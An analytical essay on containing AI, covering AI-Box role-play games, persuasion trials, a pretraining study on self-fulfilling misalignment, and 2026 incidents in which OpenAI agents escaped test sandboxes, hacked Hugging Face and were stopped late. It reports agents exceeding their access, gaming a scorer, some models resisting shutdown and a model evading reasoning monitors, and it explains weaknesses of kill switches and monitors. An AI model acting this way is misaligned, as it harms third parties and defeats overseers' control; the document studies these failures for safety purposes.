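In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who wanted to keep a new AI in sealed hardware until it had convinced them that it was safe. He thought a much smarter mind would talk them into opening the box, and they replied that they could always say no. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) told the SL4 mailing list that he had tested this twice. He played the AI and someone else played the gatekeeper, in a private chat that lasted at least two hours. He offered Nathan Russell $10 in March and David McFadzean $20 in July if they kept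 him in the box, and both let him out.

Yudkowsky wrote the full rules only after these two games. The AI's player may lie and use any argument, but can't offer real-world rewards or make real-world threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that he releases the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but he may be as unreasonable as he likes and may drop out of character. He alone decides whether the box opens, unlike Caleb in *Ex Machina*, who had to go behind Nathan's back. If the gatekeeper asks for proof that the AI's cancer cure works, the AI's player decides what the proof shows. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

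When a sceptic on the list asked what the game could prove, Yudkowsky answered that people kept saying they couldn't imagine anything that would convince them, and that the game was meant to show they were wrong. One gatekeeper who was sure of himself and still gave in is enough for that purpose. But the keepers of a real AI would need to know how often gatekeepers give in, and the record of games is a poor guide to that.

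Yudkowsky later played three more games for much higher stakes, as he recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. These gatekeepers were curious rather than convinced that they could not be persuaded. He won one game, lost two and then stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose. Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit. According to the LessWrong wiki, Corwin approached his gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. The wiki doesn't give Corwin's exact score and states only that the two men won many games but not all.

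*I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes two games Tuxedage won in 2013, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. He received $20 for playing the AI and another $40 for winning that game. He had lost an earlier game as the AI and lost two more that September.

| Player in the AI's role | Games | Releases | What the result rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | Messages on the public mailing list |
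| Yudkowsky, later | 3 | 1 | His own account |
| Corwin | 26 | No exact count | LessWrong's summary |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | 4 | 1 | His own account; another person read the log of the win and confirmed that it followed the rules |

Other people have played since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another release. Even so, Tuxedage wrote that gatekeepers should win by default. He knew of only one AI victory besides his own and Yudkowsky's, so he had apparently not heard of Corwin's series. People who lose as the AI may also never report their games, which would make releases look more common than they are.

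*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) cited Yudkowsky's result as evidence that people are vulnerable to manipulation, and said that others had replicated it. It concluded that beyond some level of intelligence, nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI. That may be sensible advice, but "replicated" is too strong, because replication requires a method others can follow and the winners keep theirs secret. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

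Yudkowsky defended the secrecy by arguing that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them, and would still believe they were safe. He is probably right. But without transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper was overwhelmed or opened the box to make a danger he believed in look more real. Most of the gatekeepers already took superintelligence seriously, and such people may be unusually willing to follow a strange argument to its conclusion. Even if Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases in five games would be consistent with a true release rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

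Having a person play the AI distorts the result in both directions. In the LessWrong discussion *ai box role plays*, one commenter argued that a real gatekeeper should be harder to persuade because the world is at stake. Another replied that a real gatekeeper might open the box if the consequences seemed better, whereas a player who wants to win will ignore consequences inside the game. For example, a real gatekeeper might have a sick child who needs the cancer cure an AI offers, but a player can turn it down and lose nothing because it is imaginary. A useful AI would also gain supporters outside the box, who could press for its release while the gatekeeper still refused.

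A real gatekeeper would also have to hold out for longer than one in an experiment. If he has a 1% chance of giving way in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, there is an even chance that he will open the box by the 69th. He might regret it afterwards. In a comment under Tuxedage's account, a person who was apparently the gatekeeper who released him wrote that, after a fair bit of thought, they no longer stood by the decision.

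### Debate champions and canvassers against AI

Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have since measured persuasion by real AI systems in controlled trials. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance, so they could not later pick the ones that gave the best result.

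In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. A computer assigned the persuader at random, and nobody told participants whether it was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The effects below are differences from the control group, in points on the same scale.

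| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, none exceeded the AI's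 average.

The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, its effect was the same as the coached debaters', to within about 1.7 points either way. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those who made more claims persuaded more. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

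This result matters most for an AI box, because operators can easily limit how fast and how much a boxed AI writes. Such a limit would have made these models only as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater. But it would also make them less useful, and the gatekeeper would still face a champion debater's level of persuasion every day.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had spent years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

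The changes mostly wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The trials have other limits, most of which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and canvassers might do better face to face. The researchers banned pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. These restrictions may have slowed the humans down, and speed seems to be the AI's main advantage. The gap might be smaller if people could paste in prepared answers.

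### An opinion, a donation and a promise

Unlike the participants who discussed policies, a gatekeeper has promised to resist, has been warned that the other side might be dangerous, and has been offered money for holding out. We also can't tell from an average shift of 13 points how many people would do something they had resolved not to do, since it could come from many people moving slightly or a few moving a lot. Among people who began opposed to a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. This is closer to a gatekeeper giving in, but probably few of those opponents had sworn to stay opposed.

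The donation is closer to opening the box because it is an action and costs the participant money, though at most a pound. But most people already think that giving to children in need is good, whereas a gatekeeper who opens the box does the one thing that everyone has agreed he must not do.

In a closer test, researchers would pay participants to refuse a particular request, tell them the AI will try to change their minds, and count how many give in over several days.

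How much the difference matters depends on what the gatekeeper promised. If he promised never to open the box, we can learn little from the persuasion trials about whether he would keep his word. The people Yudkowsky argued with in 2002 had instead promised to open it once the AI convinced them that it was safe. Under that rule the AI only has to change the gatekeeper's opinion, and he keeps his promise by letting it out. Engineers today are in a similar position when they approve an AI's request for wider access because its explanation seems sound. It helps little that the effect of persuasion fades within months, because an AI needs the gatekeeper's agreement only once.

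### Stories as training data

Language models read stories about rebellious AIs during training, and some researchers suspect that models behave badly partly because they have read that AIs do. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a controlled test of this. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, small by current standards, that differed in what they had read about AI:

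- one learned from ordinary web text;
- one learned from web text without most of its discussion of AI;
- one learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AIs misbehave;
- one learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AIs behave well in high-stakes situations.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one. The bad action would tempt an AI with aims of its own, for example by helping it gain resources or avoid shutdown. In one scenario, based on *AI 2027*, a model designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers or to the model itself. For each of 2,671 scenarios, thousands of the invented documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

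| What the model had read | Bad choices, matching documents | Bad choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI clearly affects a model's answers. Good examples have a large effect, which carries over to questions that had no matching documents. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them raised the rate by six points on the matching questions and had no effect on the others. Perhaps ordinary web text already contains so many examples of misbehaving AIs that a few more make little difference. The drop after filtering fits that idea, although the filter removed neutral as well as alarming discussion of AI.

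A model that picked at random would make the bad choice half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% may reflect near-random choices more than a tendency to choose badly. The paper's error bars cover only different wordings and orderings of the questions, not how much the results would vary if someone trained the same model again. One training run takes about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip.

Tice and colleagues then trained all four models further, as companies do before release to make models helpful and safe. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, contrary to the simple version of the hypothesis. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear early examples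 of bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They also report that other ways of adding such examples led to a lasting increase in bad choices.

Safety training therefore changed the models' answers but didn't erase the effect of their earlier reading. It is harder to tell whether a model that makes fewer bad choices on a written test has lost the tendency to make them or has learned which answers people want. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models resist further training and drift back towards what they first learned, so engineers have some reason to suspect that the tendency is still there.

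These findings don't isolate the effect of fiction, because the invented documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science-fiction passages and film plots. A model might learn as much from a research paper on deceptive AI as from *Colossus*. Developers probably gain more by adding good examples than by finding and removing bad ones. Adding good examples only in the last tenth of this early training gave most of the benefit, and the method lowered average scores on seven common tests of ability by at most four percentage points.

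### What models can do

To escape, a model would also need the right skills, whether it acted on its own or on someone's instructions. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on abilities they would need to copy themselves to other computers and keep running. In December 2025 it reported that success rates on these tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

If an escape took five steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. It might do much better if it could retry after a failure, and much worse against active defenders, whom a controlled test might not include.

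In *Import AI 467*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a more direct demonstration, in which researchers from the University of Toronto and other institutions built a prototype computer virus that uses freely available AI models to work out how to spread. The researchers designed the virus to spread, so it isn't evidence that a model would try to do so without being told. But it does suggest that a self-copying AI doesn't have to be anywhere near superintelligent.

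In other experiments, some models interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down, occasionally after testers had told them to allow the shutdown.

### When the AI is more capable than its testers

Successful persuasion in these tests is better evidence about more capable systems than failure is. If a person with two hours and no real cancer cure can persuade a gatekeeper, a superintelligence with months and a real cure presumably could too. Yudkowsky's two losses show only that he failed, so they don't show that a superintelligence would fail.

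Unlike the other tests, the persuasion trials work even if the researchers don't understand how the AI persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned participants at random, so they could measure the AI's effect from the participants' answers. The same design would work for an AI far cleverer than the researchers, as long as it was trying to persuade. An AI trying to seem harmless could be unpersuasive on purpose, so a low score would be weak evidence that it couldn't persuade people.

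The test by Tice and colleagues depends more on the model's cooperation. Its results help predict behaviour only if a model that chooses the good action on the test would also take it in practice. That may be roughly true of a small model with little idea that it is being tested, but not of a model capable of a treacherous turn, which would choose the good action on the test whatever it meant to do.

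The trials can't show how persuasive a superintelligence would be, but they do suggest a limit to how much an AI can gain by making more claims. In the slowed-down version, the AI made a third as many claims and lost about four points. If tripling the number of claims again gained four more points, an AI would have to fit about 110 claims into a conversation. At the density of the current messages, that would take more than 5,000 words. A participant reading at 240 words a minute would need 22 minutes, while the conversations now last 14. An AI far more persuasive than these models would therefore need another method, and trials of current models can't measure a method that those models don't have.

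## The incidents of 2026: how long it took to notice and stop

Unlike the AI in the persuasion trials, the AI agents that escaped in 2026 mostly didn't need to change anyone's mind, because the people who could have stopped them didn't know anything was wrong. For three of these incidents, we have dates or times from which we can calculate how long the operators took to notice the problem, stop it, or both.

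### Fifty-four days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models worked as agents on computers that were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

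The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the chapter on the company's response in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date | Event | Days since first access |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | 0 |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident; evaluations resume after repairs | 40 |
| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet | 43 |
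| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 46–48 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | 51 |
| 19 July | A security alert reaches OpenAI's staff | 54 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the alert with the attack | 55 |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down the model family's workloads | 58 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model | 60 |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down a further copy | 64 |

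Reaching the internet counts as an escape, so the first escape came on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The alert came 54 days after that first access, and OpenAI needed ten more days to shut down the last copy it found. OpenAI was training several related models in May and June, and repairs in early July cut the agents off for a few days, so this was not one continuous escape by a single agent.

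The agents were able to escape by 26 May at the latest, and one of OpenAI's teams saw a sign of the escape within days. The point of no return never came, so OpenAI had plenty of time to act on that sign.

### Why the early signs did not lead to a stop

In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the channel or realise what the agents' exchanges meant.

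Those leaders were dealing with a different symptom: on 4 July, heavy activity by agents had knocked out a shared internal service. The security team closed a weakness it knew about, removed exposed credentials (such as passwords and access keys) and rebuilt the service. The evaluations then resumed. By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet and another way to exchange messages.

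The repair fixed the fault in the service but not the behaviour that had exposed it. Ofria's first repair failed in a similar way when his digital organisms found a subtler way to pass his test. At OpenAI, one team knew that agents were getting online and another knew that agents had brought down a service, but nobody with the authority to stop the work seems to have connected the two facts.

OpenAI already had monitors that could have helped by reading another model's written reasoning and flagging trouble. It used them on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It also ran the evaluations without some of the safeguards in its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Testers learn most about dangerous abilities when the safeguards are off, but that is also when a containment failure is most dangerous.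 OpenAI later found that running the evaluation with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less common.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been by 10 July, at least nine days before the real alert. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used the incident to improve the monitors for its review. If the current system includes those improvements, catching the same incident is an easy test.

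OpenAI published two differently worded assessments on the same day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the technical report as saying that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The accompanying post says "should have" instead. "Should have" seems right to me, at least for July. A forbidden connection in May might not have justified stopping a research programme, but by 5 July OpenAI's teams together knew enough to keep the evaluations off until someone could explain what the agents had been doing.

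Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether it had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an ordinary security tool alerted OpenAI after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

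If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, that alert might never have come. Hugging Face would probably have linked the incident to OpenAI eventually, because its investigation had found one of OpenAI's addresses. But an operator can hardly rely on the victim to do this.

Outsiders have not been able to check most of this account. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week includes the attack but not the six weeks in which OpenAI missed the signs, so the explanation for the longest delay comes only from OpenAI.

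### Ten days to the last copy

OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on the same day it received the alert. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. Later that day, responders blocked the evaluation from running at all.

It took longer to stop the model everywhere else. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads involving the model's family, and they locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and models derived from it. On 29 July, staff shut down one more saved version from the same family, which they had not identified earlier. OpenAI says it had little traffic.

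This version was on OpenAI's own computers while the whole company was working on the response, yet it stayed available for ten days after the alert. Nothing suggests that it was hiding. As in *True Names*, people had ordered a stop without knowing of every copy, so a complete list of copies has to exist before anything goes wrong.

The list also has to include any models derived from the original. OpenAI was right to stop the derived models, since a model trained from another may inherit its behavior. With a self-improving AI, this could be the hardest part of the work, because the AI might have helped build most of the company's newer systems.

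### A new rule and its first test

The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident in July, which it contained about an hour after detecting it. That hour doesn't include any time the problem went unnoticed.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The small model of stopping now or waiting supports such a rule, because pausing one run for an hour does far less harm than letting a real escape continue. The monitoring that produces the alerts is a larger burden. In another post from August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

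On 20 September a research model in training got past the limits on its environment and consulted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were confused about whether to stop it, and someone did so by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

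Stan's summary in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) can also be read as counting the two and a half hours from when the agent got online. Even on that reading, the responders exceeded the 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts by at least an hour and three-quarters, assuming this alert was one of them. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused training, which the next section discusses.

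| | OpenAI, July | UK AI Security Institute, July | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first access to the alert | 54 days | Not part of the figure | At most 15 minutes |
| From the alert to the stop | First runs the same day, last copy after 10 days | About an hour | About two and a half hours |
| How it ended | Staff shut down runs and copies over several days | The Institute contained it | Staff stopped it by hand after the automatic stop failed |

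OpenAI noticed the September escape thousands of times faster than the first one. Most of that difference probably comes from having a monitor on the run at all. The main delay also shifted. In the July case, about five-sixths of the 64 days passed before the alert, whereas in September about nine-tenths of the delay came after it. Better monitoring would have made little difference in September, when staff needed a working switch and a clear idea of who should use it.

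The comparison between the Institute and OpenAI is less informative. An hour looks better than two and a half, but with one incident each, the difference could easily be luck. One incident may also have been much harder to contain than the other.

### What 35 seconds covers

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that it says halts a job's progress within 35 seconds of receiving a stop order, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

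Every research job gets an identification number. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job. Stops are delayed because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that if Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests until Control Room works again.

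This design doesn't rely on each experiment's code, which researchers write and often change. A faulty experiment can't bypass the order, because it has to go through Control Room to get anything from the model. That might have helped in September, though Diario TI points out that OpenAI's announcement doesn't explicitly connect the system to that failure.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the 35 seconds start only when the order arrives. A person or a monitor must first detect the problem and order the stop. If an alert takes 15 minutes, as it may have in September, and the responders use their full 30 minutes, the whole response takes about 46 minutes, and the switch accounts for just over 1% of it. If a monitor gives the order automatically, the total falls to less than 16 minutes, but more harmless work is stopped. CIOL adds that OpenAI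 has published neither independent test results nor the number of false alarms that led to a stop.

A 46-minute response time would have made a large difference in July. The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July and had high-level access to several parts of its network on 12 July, so most of the damage came after the first hour.

Control Room could also prevent a repeat of the overlooked copy. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the system registers every research job and that OpenAI continually checks whether anyone is running models outside it. But Control Room can only refuse output from models on computers that OpenAI controls. If an agent copied a model's weights to a stranger's server, that copy could run without Control Room's permission. A stop order also wouldn't remove ordinary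 programs that agents had already left running on other people's machines.

OpenAI described its wider precautions on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the summary in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it could not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. It no longer connects the training environments of its most advanced models to the live internet. If that separation holds, it protects better than any off switch, because an agent that never gets out doesn't have to be caught within 46 minutes.

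### The incidents without a timetable

There were many more than three incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI introduced a procedure in September for disclosing misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended) and published six reports. All six concerned behaviour from the previous six months, according to OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI's agents also probed or broke into government websites in India, Australia, Canada and the United States.

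California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the count depends heavily on what qualifies as an incident. If it is roughly right, the three cases in the table are a small, non-random sample of the total.

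Known cases also make operators look quicker than they are, because a delay can be measured only if somebody eventually notices the escape. If ten agents escape, and staff notice five within a day but never notice the other five, the published average will be under a day. Nobody knows how many escapes went undetected in 2026, but the 54-day gap shows that agents could be active for a long time before an operator understood what they were doing.

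### "Loss of control", "warning shot" and "rogue"

People have disagreed about what to call the Hugging Face incident. Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, called it a loss of control. OpenAI had clearly failed to constrain its agents, and for eight days it didn't know about the attack and did not direct or stop it. But the runs stopped when its staff ordered them to, and the company's account of the response describes no attempt by the agents to prevent this. Russell's term therefore fits the period before the alert much better than the period after.

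OpenAI uses the phrase more cautiously. It describes the incident as a "warning shot" that loss-of-control incidents are now possible, which implies that this was not one. The company has an obvious interest in the milder description, especially now that California is suing it over the stronger one. Still, the incident revealed a danger while there was time to act, as a warning shot must. The signs in late May and the outage in July did too, but OpenAI missed both. The September case suggests that the company learned a good deal from the July attack about noticing incidents, but less about stopping them.

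Critics have objected more to the word "rogue", which many headlines used. They say it suggests a machine turning on its makers, when these agents were trying to do well on a test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for answers that would let them pass, and may not have regarded this as cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

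Later evidence mostly supports this view of the motive. METR independently concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident came from those 198. Many agents continued for days because they believed the scorer would check how they had found an answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the extra work did not help them.

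But OpenAI's August report undermines the claim that the agents did not know they were doing anything wrong. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on, while others recognised the same thing and refused to take part. If some agents could recognise this, the rest can't be excused as simply unaware. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI judged the incident to be a failure of alignment as much as of security.

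The agents were "rogue" in the sense that they acted without permission, but the word is misleading if it suggests they were rebelling. The difference hardly mattered to Hugging Face, which lost the same data either way. It matters more for predicting what an agent will do when its operators try to switch it off. Russell argued that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. The same reasoning applies to an agent pursuing a test score, so these agents had a possible reason to resist, but that doesn't show that they would have.

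### What the delays imply for a self-improving AI

These incidents are mainly evidence about the people and companies that would have to stop a self-improving AI. They can't show how often such an AI would try to escape, or whether it would fight a shutdown, because none of these systems was improving itself out of control and there is no evidence that any was trying to survive.

The 54 days can't be used to estimate how long a scheming AI would stay hidden. The July agents were noisy enough to crash a shared service, and OpenAI still took another two weeks to understand what was happening. With the same monitoring, an AI that was trying to hide would probably have gone unnoticed for longer. But OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, so the figure is a poor guide to how long either kind of AI would go unnoticed today.

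The improvement in monitoring may not last. OpenAI's monitors depend largely on reading what a model writes as it reasons. In November, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades such monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests and shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested. It is also OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. thezvi says monitors with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning to lose most of its value where it matters. Even if he is too pessimistic, the 15-minute figure from September comes from a model that does not seem to have evaded its monitor, and a later model might.

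The ten days spent finding the last copy are more worrying, because the company was searching its own systems and nothing was working against it. A self-improving AI that spread copies on purpose could put them on computers its makers did not own, where neither a list of research jobs nor Control Room would help.

The delays also help operators decide how early to act. They have to set their alarm at least as far ahead of the point of no return as the time they need to notice, decide and stop. To stop the first runs, they would have needed a margin of nearly eight weeks at the speed of the July response and less than three hours at the speed of the September one.

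To see when such a margin would run out, take the earlier example of Good's intelligence explosion, in which the first generation takes a year and each later one half as long as the last. After the fourth generation, all the rest would take about 46 days in total, less than the 54 days OpenAI needed to get its first alert. An operator that slow would have to intervene before the fourth generation was finished. One that could notice and stop the AI in two and three-quarter hours would have until the thirteenth, but the nine extra generations would take only about a month and a half.

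No known system improves on anything like this schedule, but the example shows how little calendar time a faster response can gain in a real explosion. If its September performance is typical, OpenAI has already gained most of the 54 days available, and even an instant switch would add less than three hours.

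## Decisions and laws about stopping early

An operator that is slow to notice trouble has to stop its AI early, when the evidence is weak and rivals are still working. Before 2026, there was little evidence whether a leading developer would do this. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

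OpenAI had already taken a smaller step of the same kind. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company cut off its staff's access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways no earlier test had revealed. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. That decision affected only the use of a finished model, whereas some later decisions stopped training.

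### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and from ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic described its decision in a post on 31 August. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report about GPT-6.1 Astra. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks.

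| What the developer stopped | Trigger | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack and early test results on a new model, Astra | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI: work on Astra that missed new security requirements | Tests that could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability | Resumed job by job; OpenAI released Astra on 3 September |
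| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | The same concerns | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic: outside hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Came after its models had breached real organisations during tests | Lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI: all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent's escape on 20 September | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
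| OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No release; GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November |

No company stopped all its work. During the August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on its products. The pauses were also short compared with those in Bostrom's scenarios, where the best pause often lasts 3.6 months or more.

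OpenAI's limits on Astra and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are the clearest cases of stopping early, because the company acted on tests before either model had harmed anyone. Most of the other stops came after an escape.

### Which stops followed a rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had set one relevant rule in advance. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company must "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

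On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused the work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. The framework arguably required more than this partial halt. OpenAI could answer that it had specified the new requirements by then, so it was free to continue any work that met them.

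But OpenAI wrote those requirements after the model existed. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before it had any Critical model, but on 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had set the trigger for stopping in advance, but not the conditions for starting again. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first announcement about the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

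The two-week training pause fits the rule less well, and OpenAI seems to have improvised it. If the pause was already over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, it began by 4 August, before the company had reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI cited both Astra and the Hugging Face attack as background, although it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, so an attack alone does not trigger them.

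The company improvised in September too. The 30-minute rule applied only to the run that had set off the alert, but the company stopped far more than that. It also abandoned the model that had escaped. Stan quotes its incident report: "We will not resume training this particular model."

### The evidence for starting again

OpenAI's evidence for restarting came mostly from its own tests. Before releasing Astra, it used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, though a model might behave well only because it recognised the situation.

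Good results for one version also don't carry over to the next. About a month after OpenAI restarted its large run for future versions of Astra, the press reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a fault that Astra had seemed not to have.

To end the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents escaped in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. According to ANI, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity". That wording does not rule out a route that a determined agent could find.

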